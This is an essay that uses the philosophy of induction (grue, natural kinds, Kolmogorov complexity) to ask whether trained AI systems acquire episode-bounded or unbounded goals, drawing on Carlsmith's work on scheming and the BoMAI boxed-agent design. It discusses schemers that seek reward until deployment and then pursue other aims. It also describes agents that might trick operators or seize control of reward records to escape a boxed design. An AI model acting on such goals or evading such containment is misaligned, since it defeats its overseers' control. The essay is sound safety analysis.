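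For the philosopher Richard Boyd, a natural kind is a family of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Biological species are the usual example. Members of a species share most of its typical features, but there may be no single feature they all must have. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, finds the underlying problem in John Locke. If samples of a substance have some power because of their inner structure, we have reason to expect the same power in new samples only if we have reason to think they share that structure. Emeralds are green because of their chemistry, which emeralds still in the ground share. No mechanism connects a stone's colour with the date someone first looks at it, so grue fails this test.

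### A long life, or an even number of weeks

Lewis extends the argument from beliefs to desires. A person's behavior might fit two desires equally well. One is the desire for a long life. The other is the desire for a long life unless the person was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis thinks we should attribute the first desire because its content is more natural, just as we should attribute the belief that emeralds are green rather than the belief that they are grue.

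The Monday desire switches to a different aim, like the system that seeks reward until deployment and then makes paperclips. The bounded goal only adds a restriction, so a closer comparison is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, which pairs "being electrically charged" with the less natural "being electrically charged and not part of a fish". Charge works the same way inside a fish as outside, so the extra clause marks no real difference. "In this episode" is like "not part of a fish" if a point of reward is much the same on either side of an episode's end, but not if something important changes there.

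We can't use Lewis's rule to predict what training will produce. The rule is about what it is for a creature to have a desire, and it chooses between descriptions that fit all of the creature's dispositions, including those that no situation has yet brought out. Suppose developers never offered an agent the button that gains 1 point now and loses 10 in the next episode, but the agent would press it if they did. Then the unbounded goal doesn't fit the agent's dispositions, however natural that goal is.

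The rule would matter if the agent had no settled disposition. Lewis considers a person who has only added small numbers. *Quadding* is the same as adding until one of the numbers passes a certain limit, and then it always gives 5. Given a very large number, this person might do neither and complain that the problem is too hard. Lewis still concludes that the person had intended to add, because quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Similarly, an assistant might respond to its first trade-off between episodes by asking the user what to do. Its dispositions would then not settle its time horizon, and on Lewis's view naturalness would help to decide what it had wanted.

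### Two kinds of ending

Lewis also explains what makes a boundary natural, using the example of a cat called Bruce. Where Bruce ends, the density of matter and the mix of chemical elements change abruptly. The cat-shaped chunk of air, carpet and other matter that is always a few steps behind Bruce has no such changes at its edge, and far fewer chains of cause and effect run through it. Lewis adds that a property is more natural if it belongs only to things with well-marked boundaries. "In this episode" should therefore be a fairly natural restriction if episodes have well-marked boundaries, and a poor one if they don't.

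Developers might train an AI in a simulated game that restarts after each episode, or as an assistant that helps a user write a long report and saves drafts in a shared folder. In both cases, they give reward separately for each episode, and they count each of the assistant's conversations as one episode.

| At the end of the episode | Game | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Empties | Empties, though saved notes remain |
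| Surroundings | Return to the starting position | Stay as the assistant left them |
| Other people | There are none | The user continues with the report |
| Reward total | Closes | Closes |

The end of the game is probably the sharpest causal break in the agent's existence. People have nothing like it, because even after a night's sleep they keep their memories and wake in the same surroundings. The game also fits Boyd's definition of a natural kind. The empty memory, the starting position and the step counter at zero always occur together because one piece of code produces them all. An agent that detects one can therefore infer the others, as a natural kind should allow.

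But the sharper the break between games, the less the choice of horizon matters within a game. If nothing carries over from one game to the next, both goals lead to the same acts. We most need a theory of natural kinds here, because the training record can't show which goal the agent has. Yet we learn the agent's horizon only if developers later move it somewhere with less sharp breaks, and there it is unclear what "until the game ends" would cover, since most of the world doesn't restart.

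The break may also be too sharp for the agent to form a concept of it. The agent takes no action after the last move and begins the next game with no memory of the previous one, so it never compares the two sides of the boundary. If the network does learn to represent the episode as a unit, it must do so through parameters that thousands of separate games have shaped.

The assistant's episode looks more like the chunk behind Bruce. The assistant's memory empties when the conversation ends, but the folder and the user stay the same. The developers could instead total the reward after every twenty messages without changing the report. The report, the project and the user are more clearly marked units in this setting. A goal such as finishing the report might end halfway through one conversation or after ten. So if training extends the most natural units, it may produce a goal that lasts as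 long as the task, rather than the bounded or the unbounded goal. Carlsmith similarly worries that discussing everything in terms of episodes makes them seem a more natural unit for a model's motives than they are.

Where developers stop counting reward still affects the model, because it changes which consequences an update responds to. Boyd's paper is relevant because it replies to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who doubted that socially defined categories could be natural kinds. When we classify people, they may change how they see themselves and how they behave, so the divisions between them depend partly on how we classify them. Training has an especially direct loop of this type, because developers decide where an episode ends and the model changes in response.

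Boyd answers that a kind can be social and still count as natural if we need it for explanation or prediction. We then have to discover what belongs to the kind, because that depends on the causal structure of the world. The incentivized episode, the period whose consequences affect training, fits this description well. Developers can be wrong about where it ends, as the experiments with population-based training showed.

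This makes the incentivized episode a useful kind for someone explaining how a model developed, but it doesn't follow that the model itself groups events this way. A doctor can explain a fever by a virus the patient has never heard of. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, discusses Goodman's more modest view that kinds are relevant to one purpose or another, and that little more can be said in general. The assistant's work with the user makes the report relevant. The line between rewards becomes relevant to the assistant only if tracking it helps it get more reward.

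The properties that define a kind can also separate after training. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that we should define kinds by how stably their properties stay together, whether or not a mechanism explains it. Every training episode might end with both an emptied memory and a closed reward total. If the developers later give the assistant a permanent memory, only the closed total remains, and only if they keep training. The assistant may have learned to stop caring at the end of an episode because of the emptied memory, the closed total or both. All three possibilities fit the training record, but they lead to different results once the properties separate.

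### The shape of a horizon

Another definition of naturalness is geometric. In *Induction, Conceptual Spaces and Ai* (1990), the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors argued that traditional theories of induction start from a given language and so don't go deep enough. Gärdenfors represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities. Colours, for example, have a hue, a saturation and a brightness, and similar colours lie close together. A natural property is then a *convex* region, which means that everything between two points in the region is also in the region:

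$$x, y \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda x + (1-\lambda)y \in R \quad \text{for every } 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

We can test whether grue is convex by plotting each stone by its hue and the date it is first examined. A green stone first examined three days before *t* and a blue stone first examined a day after *t* are both grue. The point halfway between them represents a blue-green stone first examined a day before *t*, which is not grue because it isn't green. The region for grue is therefore not convex, while the region for green is, since any hue between two greens is green on any date.

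Someone who grew up with "grue" could replace hue with a dimension that flips at *t*, and then grue would be convex and green would not. Gärdenfors replies that we can't choose the dimensions freely. A creature's conceptual space develops as it interacts with the world, and researchers can estimate the dimensions of that space from the creature's similarity judgments.

We can apply the same test to goals. Suppose an agent plays 100-move games one after another, and the moves are numbered continuously across games. We plot each reward by the move on which the agent acts and the move on which the reward arrives. Under the bounded goal, a reward on move 99 matters to an agent acting on move 1, and a reward on move 199 matters to an agent acting on move 101. The point halfway between these is an action on move 51 and a reward on move 149. That action and reward fall in different games, so the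 reward doesn't matter and the bounded goal fails the test. The unbounded goal passes because its region contains every reward that comes after the action.

Now change the dimensions to the number of moves left in the game and the number of moves until the reward. The bounded goal counts every reward that is no further away than the end of the game:

$$\{(m, d) : 0 \le d \le m\}$$

Here *m* is the number of moves left and *d* is the delay. The agent cares about a reward 80 moves away when it has 90 moves left, and about an immediate reward when it has 10 left. It also cares about the midpoint of these two cases, a reward 40 moves away with 50 moves left. The cases in which it cares about the reward form a single triangle, so the bounded goal is now convex. The unbounded goal is also convex in this space.

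So the result depends on whether the network has a running clock or a countdown. A network that plays well near the end of a game probably has something like a countdown, which would make the bounded goal as well-shaped as the unbounded one. A countdown is harder to learn for a chat assistant that can't tell when the user will leave.

Convexity is also a weak test. Gärdenfors treats it as necessary for a property to be natural, but not sufficient. Even "reward until midnight on 1 June" passes if we plot rewards by date, because any date between two dates before the deadline is also before the deadline. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández Conde argues that the requirement causes problems even within Gärdenfors's own theory. Later, in *What are natural concepts?*, Douven and Gärdenfors (2018) propose that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity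 space, and in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) combines Gärdenfors's idea with a measure of complexity.

### Ten thousand tokens or five minutes

The incentivized episode is a period of calendar time, because it depends on how late a consequence can come and still affect an update. A model may instead measure time in tokens or steps, in which case a limit in one unit may not be a limit in the other.

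An assistant might train with a simulated user who replies at once. If the conversation advances by 50 tokens a second and no episode is longer than 10,000 tokens, an episode lasts at most 200 seconds. "Reward within the next 10,000 tokens" and "reward within the next five minutes" then both cover every reward that the assistant could earn from an action in that episode. The two predicates again fit the same evidence, but they cover different rewards once the assistant has real users, who take time to reply.

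If *g*ₖ is the time that passes before the *k*th token, the time taken by *N* tokens is:

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k$$

A limit on *N* limits *T* only if there is also a limit on the gaps between tokens. Carlsmith notes that a user might wait a long time before replying. If a user leaves after 500 tokens and returns a week later, the consequences of the assistant's first answer are still within the 10,000 tokens, but far outside the five minutes. An agent that controlled when it ran could make an investment, produce no tokens for twenty years, and then collect the proceeds within its token limit.

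The conversion is unreliable in the other direction too. Five minutes contain 15,000 tokens at fifty tokens a second, but 1.5 million at five thousand a second. The goals of a model with a five-minute horizon could therefore cover far more of its own future work on faster hardware, even though the horizon is still five minutes.

Carlsmith thinks this favours goals that reach past the episode, because a goal stays within the episode only if it stays within some period of calendar time. This is a good argument against expecting a goal that ends exactly where the episode does, but a weaker one for expecting an unbounded goal. A model's goal could cover only its next 10,000 tokens, which an assistant in constant use may produce within a few minutes. Which unit the model extends depends on what it learns to measure, and it may learn to measure calendar time late, when it begins to understand its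 training or to act in the outside world. Carlsmith adds that models may have very different memory processes from people, which would further complicate the conversion between the model's unit and calendar time.

### Kinds that people cannot see

Lewis's natural properties don't depend on anyone's mind, and Boyd's kinds depend on causes. Quine and Gärdenfors give the learner's own sense of similarity a larger role. To predict a learned goal, we need to know how the learner groups things. Divisions in the world matter here only if they affect the network's inputs or how it changes.

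The way humans group things may be a poor guide to how a network groups them. Buckner (2020) argues this in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, using *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered to make a network go wrong. In a well-known case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see any difference, and the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An image made to fool one network often fools others, which may even give it the same wrong label. This is evidence against the early view, held by many researchers, that such networks had picked up random noise in their training data.

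Buckner relies mainly on experiments that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. They trained networks only on adversarial images and found that the networks still classified new, ordinary photographs well. When they trained networks on images without the features that people can't recognize, those networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. The removed features had carried real information about new cases, so they were projectible in Goodman's terms, although no person had ever projected them.

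This weakens the inference from "unnatural to us" to "unlikely to be learned". Quine gave a reason to trust our own sense of similarity, but no reason to think that other groupings would fail. Buckner compares the networks to birds with an extra type of colour receptor, which can see striking patterns in plumage that looks plain to us. A network's horizon might likewise depend on some mixture of the length of the text, the tone of the user's last message and the number of files open, which happened to predict where rewards stopped. Such a horizon would correspond to neither "this episode" nor "forever".

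The groupings people and networks use overlap to some extent. Buckner also reports experiments by Zhou and Firestone, who showed people images that fool networks, including some that look like nonsense. People could guess the network's label much more often than chance. A language model's groupings should overlap further with ours, because it learns from text whose writers already divide the world into games, tasks and conversations. But even networks trained on the same data may group things differently, as Yang and Park found with their maps of cities.

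Buckner warns against treating every useful feature as a real one. Some are *artifacts*, which carry information but come partly from the method of observation. A lens flare in a photograph helps us work out where the sun was, but its shape depends on the lens, and nobody standing in the scene would have seen it. The assistant's episode boundary is similar. It helps predict which consequences affect reward, but it comes from the training set-up, not from the report or the user. As Buckner says of artifacts in general, whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. The director of a recent *Star Trek* film wanted lens flares. Similarly, developers who want a model to ignore later episodes would want this boundary to shape its goal.

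Buckner suggests that researchers separate artifacts from real features by varying their methods and intervening on the feature to see what changes. They could do this with horizons by resetting the game and totaling the reward at different intervals. For example, they could train an agent on hundred-move games in which nothing done in the first half affects reward in the second, and total the reward separately for each half. They could then offer the agent two new trades in the first half of a game: giving up a point to gain several in the second half, and giving up a point to gain several in the next game. An agent whose horizon follows the reward total should refuse both. One whose horizon follows the reset should accept only the trade within the game, and one with the unbounded goal should accept both.

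## Can simplicity decide between the two goals?

The stamp collector's goal seemed simpler without a deadline because it takes fewer words to state in English. Computer scientists measure simplicity by counting the bits in a computer program, which depends less on the quirks of one language. We can use this measure to estimate how many bits each kind of end point adds to a goal.

### The shortest program

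The *description length* of something, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, gives the example of a string of a million zeros, which is long but very easy to describe. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

The program runs on a *universal machine*, which can carry out any computation if someone gives it the right instructions. On a machine *U*, the description length of *x* is:

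$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here |*p*| is the number of bits in the program *p*. A different machine, or a different programming language, gives a different length. But anyone with a program in language *Q* can run it in language *P* by first adding an interpreter, which is a program that carries out *Q*'s instructions. The interpreter has the same length whatever comes after it. So, as Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains, there is a constant *c* for each pair of languages such that:

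$$|K_P(x) - K_Q(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x$$

If *c* is 1,000 bits, it hardly matters when two descriptions differ by billions of bits, but it can matter a great deal when comparing goals. Suppose the bounded goal is 10 bits longer than the unbounded one in *P*. Each goal's length in *Q* can differ from its length in *P* by up to 1,000 bits, so in *Q* the bounded goal could be anywhere from 2,010 bits longer than the unbounded goal to 1,990 bits shorter. The theorem guarantees that the two languages agree on which goal is simpler only if the gap is more than 2*c*, or 2,000 bits here, and specifying a single end point is unlikely to take that many.

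In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith notes that people often ignore the constant, and he is unsure when this is safe. Some discussions seem to assume one objective simplicity, which all the measures track imperfectly. Carlsmith calls this view "simplicity realism" and prefers not to assume it.

There is also no general method for finding the shortest program. If a program produces an object, the object's description length is at most the program's length, but someone may later find a shorter program. The figures below are therefore rough description lengths in particular languages, and none was measured in a real network.

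### What an end point costs

In a language where "reward" is a basic term and a goal applies at all times unless the program adds a limit, the program for the unbounded goal needs no extra terms.

"Reward until step *D*" has to specify *D*. Picking out an arbitrary step from *N* takes about log₂ *N* bits, which is 10 bits for a thousand steps, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. The instruction to stop adds a small fixed number of bits. Some cut-offs have shorter descriptions. Step 1,000,000 can be written as 10⁶, while step 734,219 probably has no description much shorter than its digits.

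"Reward until this episode ends" contains no number, so it takes as many bits to describe in episode 3 as in episode 300, however long training lasts. How many bits it takes depends on what the system already represents. Describing an episode from scratch, including the emptied memory, the reset and the closed reward total, might take hundreds of bits. If a network already has a feature that responds to the end of an episode, the goal only has to refer to that feature, and picking one feature out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. The relevant length is therefore that of the goal given the rest of the model. If every episode lasted exactly 100 steps, a system could also do without the concept of an episode and stop at the next multiple of 100.

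One way to measure the simplicity of a network, which Carlsmith attributes to Hubinger, is to imagine rewriting what the network does in a language such as Python and to count the length of the code. Programmers often call the variable that marks the end of an episode `done`. A loop that adds up reward might then begin in one of these ways:

| Goal | First line of the loop | Characters |
|---|---|---|
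| Unbounded | `while True:` | 11 |
| Indexed cut-off | `while not done:` | 15 |
| Dated cut-off | `while step < 734219:` | 20 |

The bounded goal is only four characters longer than the unbounded one, but this is because another part of the program has already defined `done`.

The first loop also never finishes, so the program never gets a total for comparing two plans. An agent whose goal is reward forever needs some way to handle endless sums, such as a discount factor or a very large but finite number of episodes. Specifying either takes extra bits, even in a language where "forever" is the default, unless the agent already discounts rewards within an episode. It can then reuse the same factor beyond the episode, as Hubinger suggested to Dai.

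In a language whose basic term is e-reward, or reward in the current episode, the bounded goal needs nothing extra, while the unbounded goal needs an instruction to count e-reward in every later episode as well. If the language has loops, this instruction is short and fixed in length. The unbounded goal becomes a list of a thousand items only in a language that has no way to express "and so on".

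| Goal | Extra length if "always" is the default | Extra length if "in this episode" is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | None, apart from a rule for endless sums | A fixed cost for "and in every later episode" |
| Indexed cut-off | A fixed cost, small if the system already represents the episode | None |
| Arbitrary dated cut-off | About log₂ *N* bits and a fixed cost | About log₂ *N* bits and a fixed cost |

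The unbounded goal is shorter in the first language and the bounded goal is shorter in the second. The dated goal is always longer than one of them, but it isn't always the longest of the three. A system with no concept of an episode might need 200 bits to describe one and only 20 bits to specify a date, which would make the dated goal shorter than the bounded one.

A language could have its own symbol for step 734,219, just as speakers of "grue" have a word with *t* built into it, and that would make one dated goal very short. But no language can do this for many dates, because there are only 1,023 strings of fewer than ten bits. At least 998,977 of the million possible cut-offs therefore need ten bits or more. This partly answers Goodman, because it holds whichever words we start with. We can prove that nearly all the cut-offs are complex, though not that any particular one is. The proof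 doesn't help us choose between the bounded goal and the unbounded one, since these are only two goals and a language can have a short word for each.

We can also turn bits into probabilities. Under a *simplicity prior*, each extra bit halves the probability that we give a goal before seeing any evidence:

$$P(g) \propto 2^{-K(g)}$$

A cut-off at one arbitrary step among a million then makes a goal about a million times less likely. But there are a million such goals, so their combined probability is reduced only by the fixed factor for having a cut-off at all. We should therefore be very confident that a system's goal won't stop at step 734,219, or at any other arbitrary step we name in advance, but much less confident that it has no cut-off. Training helps by eliminating goals whose cut-offs fall within the training period. If training covers the first 900,000 of the million steps, the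 surviving goals with cut-offs have only a tenth of the total weight that such goals had before training.

### Is grue too complicated?

To people who start with "grue" and "bleen", it is "green" that seems needlessly complicated. Aaronson compares them to programmers whose language has no multiplication, only this function:

$$F(x,y) = 17x - y - x^2 + 2xy$$

They could still multiply, because *xy* is half of *F*(*x*, *y*) − *F*(*x*, 0) + *y*. A sensible programmer would define multiplication this way once and never use *F* directly again. Similarly, someone who grew up with "grue" could define "green" once and then use it freely. The awkward vocabulary adds a constant length to each of their descriptions, which matters less as they learn about more complicated things. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-*n* effect", where *n* is the size of the learning problem.

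Aaronson doesn't claim that this solves the riddle. The choice of basic words could still affect what we predict about the next emerald, and an analysis of language can't explain why green goes with "the grain of the world". The choice between our two goals is about as small as a learning problem can be. A network may need the concept of an episode for many other purposes and define it only once, but whether its goal stops at the end of the episode is a single decision, so the constant never becomes negligible.

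The constant is no longer a limit if one language can express things that the other can't. Aaronson's example is a person who has never learned about differential equations and could use Newton's mechanics only through a huge table of solutions. To that person, the mechanics would seem as clumsy as the old astronomy of epicycles. Similarly, a network with no way to represent "every later episode" would have to represent the unbounded goal as a long list, and no choice of vocabulary would shorten it.

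Scorzato tries to solve the riddle by restricting which languages count. The problem is worse than grue suggests, because we can write any theory as a single short equation. We rearrange each law so that one side is zero, square the other sides, add them together and call the sum Ξ. The whole theory is then Ξ = 0. No measure of simplicity can rank theories if we allow this. Scorzato rules it out on the grounds that we can't measure Ξ directly.

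The requirement is that a single direct measurement gives a value with an unbroken range of error. A thermometer can give 20 degrees, plus or minus 1, but one reading can't mean "about 20 or about 30". Suppose that we first examine a green emerald very close to *t*, using a clock that may be slightly wrong. Our ranges for the colour and the time are both unbroken. But in terms of grue and bleen, the stone is either grue and examined before *t* or bleen and examined after it, so the result splits into two separate regions. A supporter of grue could draw one large region around both, but this would include possibilities that the instruments ruled out. Or they could propose new physics with a detector that responds to grue itself, which adds at least one basic quantity to the theory. Grue therefore makes the theory either less accurate or more complex.

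Scorzato then defines a theory's complexity by its shortest formulation among those that allow the same measurements with the same precision. This restriction rules out Ξ = 0 in general and puts grue at a disadvantage that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words.

A network's inputs are the closest thing it has to direct measurements. A game-playing agent may receive a signal at the end of each episode, so it can always tell which rewards fall inside the episode, and E-reward is as easy to read off as reward. An assistant may be unsure whether a user who returns after a week is continuing the old conversation or starting a new one. A point of reward might then belong to this episode or the next, and "reward in this episode" splits in much the same way as grue. So this test can count against the bounded goal in one environment and not in another. The test is also weaker for goals than for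 predictions. Scorzato's supporter of grue has to give up either accuracy or simplicity, but a goal doesn't predict anything, so it has no accuracy to lose.

Neth, in *Random Emeralds*, gives a Bayesian answer that doesn't rely on simplicity. Green and grue fit the evidence *E* equally well, so it leaves the ratio of their probabilities where it was:

$$\frac{P(\text{all green} \mid E)}{P(\text{all grue} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{all green})}{P(\text{all grue})}$$

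If we end up more confident in green, we must have started out more confident in it. Many Bayesians accept this, but without a reason for favoring green, it can look like a prejudice against grue.

Neth finds the reason in how we collect emeralds. Suppose we draw ten at random, and the grue hypothesis implies five green ones followed by five blue ones. Five green and five blue stones can come in 252 orders. If the draw is random and a stone's colour doesn't depend on when we draw it, these orders are all equally likely, so the grue hypothesis has a probability of at most 1 in 252. With fifty emeralds, of which only the first five are green, the limit is 1 in 2,118,760. In a simplicity prior, that is a penalty of about 21 bits. "All emeralds are green" has no such limit, because ten green stones can come in only one order. We can't use the same argument in favour of grue, because whether a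 stone is grue depends on when we examine it.

A system that seeks reward until deployment and then makes paperclips also singles out one order of episodes, with all the reward-seeking ones first. Neth's limit would make that order very unlikely if developers drew the training episodes at random from all the episodes the system will ever go through, but they don't. Even if they did, the limit wouldn't distinguish the bounded goal from the unbounded one, since each goal leads the system to do the same kind of thing in every episode.

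### Fifty parameters out of a trillion

Training doesn't write programs, so it may not favour goals that can be written as short programs. Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses to represent a goal, because parameters are limited and training could use any spare ones to earn more reward. He also cites some direct evidence of a bias towards simplicity, from experiments in which untrained networks with random parameters were more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones.

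Carlsmith warns against defining simplicity in a way that makes the argument empty. If we call a goal simple because training is likely to find it, then "training finds simple goals" is true whatever training does. Similarly, if everyone in a town is equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". We could call the first hypothesis simpler because it is more probable, but we would learn nothing new about the murder.

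Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save, starting with the number needed for a whole concept. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. The saving would be smaller still, because a capable model needs the concept of honesty to understand the world, whether or not honesty is its goal. We should therefore count only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into something it pursues.

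The goal might contain only a pointer, such as "pursue concept number 12,634". If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a quadrillion, we could give each one a different string of 50 bits, so an efficient scheme needs no more than 50 bits per concept on average. At one parameter per bit, a pointer to a typical concept takes at most 50 parameters, or one part in twenty billion of the model. Carlsmith compares goals that would motivate scheming with goals that wouldn't, and concludes that the difference in simplicity is probably tiny. The difference between our two goals should be even smaller, because both contain the same pointer to reward and differ only in the end point.

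But fifty bits can also be a huge advantage, since under a simplicity prior they make one goal about a quadrillion times as likely as another. Their importance depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity matters only because a model can use spare parameters to get more reward, saving fifty out of a trillion makes almost no difference. If training is more like a lottery in which each extra bit halves a goal's chances, the fifty bits are decisive. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to mean something like the lottery, with training selecting models in proportion to their simplicity.

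Training can overcome even very long odds. In another of Carlsmith's examples, 2¹⁰⁰ goals would lead to scheming for every one that wouldn't. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of remaining goals, a hundred steps are enough to overcome this, and a large training run may have more than a million. But those steps can favour one of our two goals only if the goals earn different rewards, which they don't if every episode is independent. Carlsmith suggests thinking of a buyer who wants the cheapest house but also has other, poorly understood preferences. Price is usually the best guide to what this person will buy, but if two houses cost exactly the same, even a weak preference for something else could decide the choice.

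We also can't assume an arbitrarily strong bias toward simplicity. If training always produced the simplest possible long-term goal, the model might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, even if hydrogen had never come up in training. Carlsmith finds this implausible. A bias that strong would replace reward with another goal, not just remove its time limit. So anyone who expects the model to pursue reward forever must assume that training produces goals close to those that were relevant during training. Carlsmith points out that reward on the episode was especially relevant, which is a reason to think the model can easily represent that goal too.

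A bias toward simplicity is also easier to justify for beliefs than for goals. One explanation for the success of neural networks is that patterns in the real world tend to be simple, so a learner that prefers simple patterns makes better predictions. If emeralds are green and not grue, a learner biased toward green will predict their colour correctly after *t*. But, as Carlsmith notes, there are no "true goals" for a network to discover unless some form of moral realism is correct. A network that prefers simple goals would be like a person who doesn't believe in moral facts but still favours a simple morality, out of a habit that is useful in science. It is quite possible for a network to have such a habit, because the same parameters and updates produce both its beliefs and its goals, but we can't infer that it does from the fact that the world is simple.

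### Counting goals

People sometimes present the case for simple goals together with a *counting argument*. A model that schemes to gain power later can have almost any goal, such as producing paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and still perform well in training. A model that performs well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the models that get high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

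Carlsmith gives some weight to a vaguer version of this, but doubts that we can go straight from the number of goals to a probability. Suppose a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know which kind of food Bob likes, it isn't clear that we should bet ten to one on his eating Chinese food.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the counting argument altogether. They point out that of the functions that fit a network's training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, so the same reasoning would imply that networks almost never generalize, which is false.

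A thousand different time horizons fit the training record of a coding agent with 999 independent episodes left after this one. If we treat them as equally likely, "this episode only" and "every remaining episode" each get a probability of 0.1%. We would then expect the agent's goal to end after some arbitrary number of episodes, such as 412. We would also expect emeralds to change from green to blue at some point, because there is a different grue for every *t*. To avoid this, we have to give some goals more weight than others, and the result then depends on those weights rather than on how many goals there are.

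### An agent with a built-in end point

Developers could avoid the problem by writing the horizon into the agent themselves. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent, called Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI). In each episode, it chooses its actions to maximize the reward it expects from that episode alone.

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can only print text, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. The agent can therefore affect the outside world only after its rewards for the episode are final, so it seems to have no reason to seek power there. Nobody could build this agent in practice, since it would have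 to consider a vast range of possible worlds in full detail. But its goal is bounded by definition, so no inductive bias can change that.

The agent still has to learn what its reward depends on. At the start of each episode, it adopts the single most probable *world-model*, a program that predicts the agent's observations and rewards. In one world-model, the reward is whatever the operator enters. In another, it is whatever number the computer's memory contains at some later time. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the two make identical predictions. But an agent that believed the second one could try to trick the operator into later starting a process outside the room that would set the stored number to its maximum. It would then be trying to influence the outside world to achieve a goal that covers only the current episode.

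The original safety proof dealt with such world-models through several assumptions about the agent's prior. In the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen (2019) first called one of them the Natural Prior Assumption, then renamed it the No Grue Assumption in an update on 30 May 2019. It excluded world-models that run one subroutine at some times, or for some sequences of actions, and a different subroutine otherwise. For example, the reward might be what the operator enters until episode 10,000, and from then on what the memory contains a year later. Up to episode 10,000, every reward fits this hypothesis as well as the simple one that the reward is always what the operator enters, as with grue and green.

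The switch could also depend on the agent's actions. A world-model might be right about everything the agent has done but predict a large reward for a plan it has never tried. The evidence can't count against this prediction until the agent tries the plan, and the designers want to prevent it from doing so.

The No Grue Assumption didn't cover a world-model in which the reward always comes from memory, because that model never switches. For that model, the proof relied on a separate Useless Computation Assumption and a prior that penalized slow programs. To predict what the memory will contain in a year, a world-model has to simulate a year of the outside world, which takes a lot of computation.

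In the comments on Cohen's post, Christiano showed how a world-model could avoid most of the penalty. An accurate simulation of the room would take at least 10¹⁵ steps, so the prior would count heavily against it. A rival program could use the same physics to precompute its predictions for the first *N* episodes and store them in a table. This would add only a few bits, mainly to specify *N*. An arbitrary *N* takes log₂ *N* bits to specify, but this program can use an enormous number that has a short description. Christiano estimated that the penalty would have no effect until the number of episodes was too large for any program of less than about a trillion bits to specify. Cohen awarded the comment a $90 prize and changed the prior to count the number of states in the machine that simulates the world. This change also made the No Grue Assumption easier to assess.

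Christiano also doubted that the proof needed all this machinery. He argued that whenever the agent acts on a false world-model, it tests that model, and the model loses probability if its predictions fail, so the agent can make only finitely many such mistakes. Cohen replied that the proof should not depend on the agent behaving dangerously in the meantime. Relying on such behaviour would be like waiting until after *t* to find out whether emeralds are grue, when a single blue emerald could be a disaster.

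The version that appeared at the AAAI conference in February 2020 dropped both assumptions and used a different prior. Each world-model now has a small working memory of ℓ cells for use during an episode and an unlimited memory for use only between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.001, every extra cell makes a world-model a thousand times less likely. Predicting events in the sealed room takes some of these cells, but the outside world can be updated between episodes, using the unlimited memory. The prior therefore favours world-models in which everything outside the room stands still during an episode, and an agent has no reason to interfere with a world it believes is frozen.

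Cohen and colleagues replaced the old assumptions with a Space Requirements Assumption, which states that any sufficiently accurate world-model that links the episode's rewards to the agent's effects on the outside world needs more of this memory than the true world-model. If this holds, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless world-models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. As a first test, they looked at agents that had performed above the median on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard and found that these agents used more memory in larger environments. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), they explain that their result needs a prior that limits memory, whereas earlier work had developed priors that limit computing time.

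This prior also works against the world-model that switches at episode 10,000. Specifying the date takes only a few bits, so a penalty on description length would barely affect this model. But each world-model has a single value of ℓ for its entire run, so one that will simulate the outside world during episodes after the switch needs the extra cells from the beginning. Those cells lower its prior weight before it makes any unusual predictions. Under this prior, whether a hypothesis counts as gerrymandered depends less on the language that describes it than on the memory it needs, although someone still has to choose the type of machine.

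The proof covers only the long run. For the earlier period, Cohen and colleagues rely on an informal argument. A human sometimes makes the agent's choices for a whole episode, and the agent can learn very early from these episodes that opening the door ends the reward. Cohen and colleagues expect this to happen long before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make plans there.

An ordinary network has neither a hand-written goal nor a hand-picked prior, so its beliefs could undo a bounded goal in the same way. Suppose a model cares only about its reward for the current episode, but believes that this reward is whatever the developers' records show a year from now. It would still press the button that loses it 10 points in the next episode, so it would pass the test for a bounded goal. But it would also have a reason to gain control of the records. If nobody had ever edited them,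 nothing in the model's training would have contradicted its belief.

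## Does it matter that all the evidence was gathered inside episodes?

The gemologist examined every emerald in the notebook before *t*, and every reward that shaped a trained system arrived in time for an update to use it. Statisticians routinely ask whether how someone collected a sample could have produced the pattern in it. Some philosophers think this question also solves Goodman's riddle. On their view, it is enough to notice that the emeralds were grue partly because someone examined them before *t*, so we don't need a general ban on predicates like "grue".

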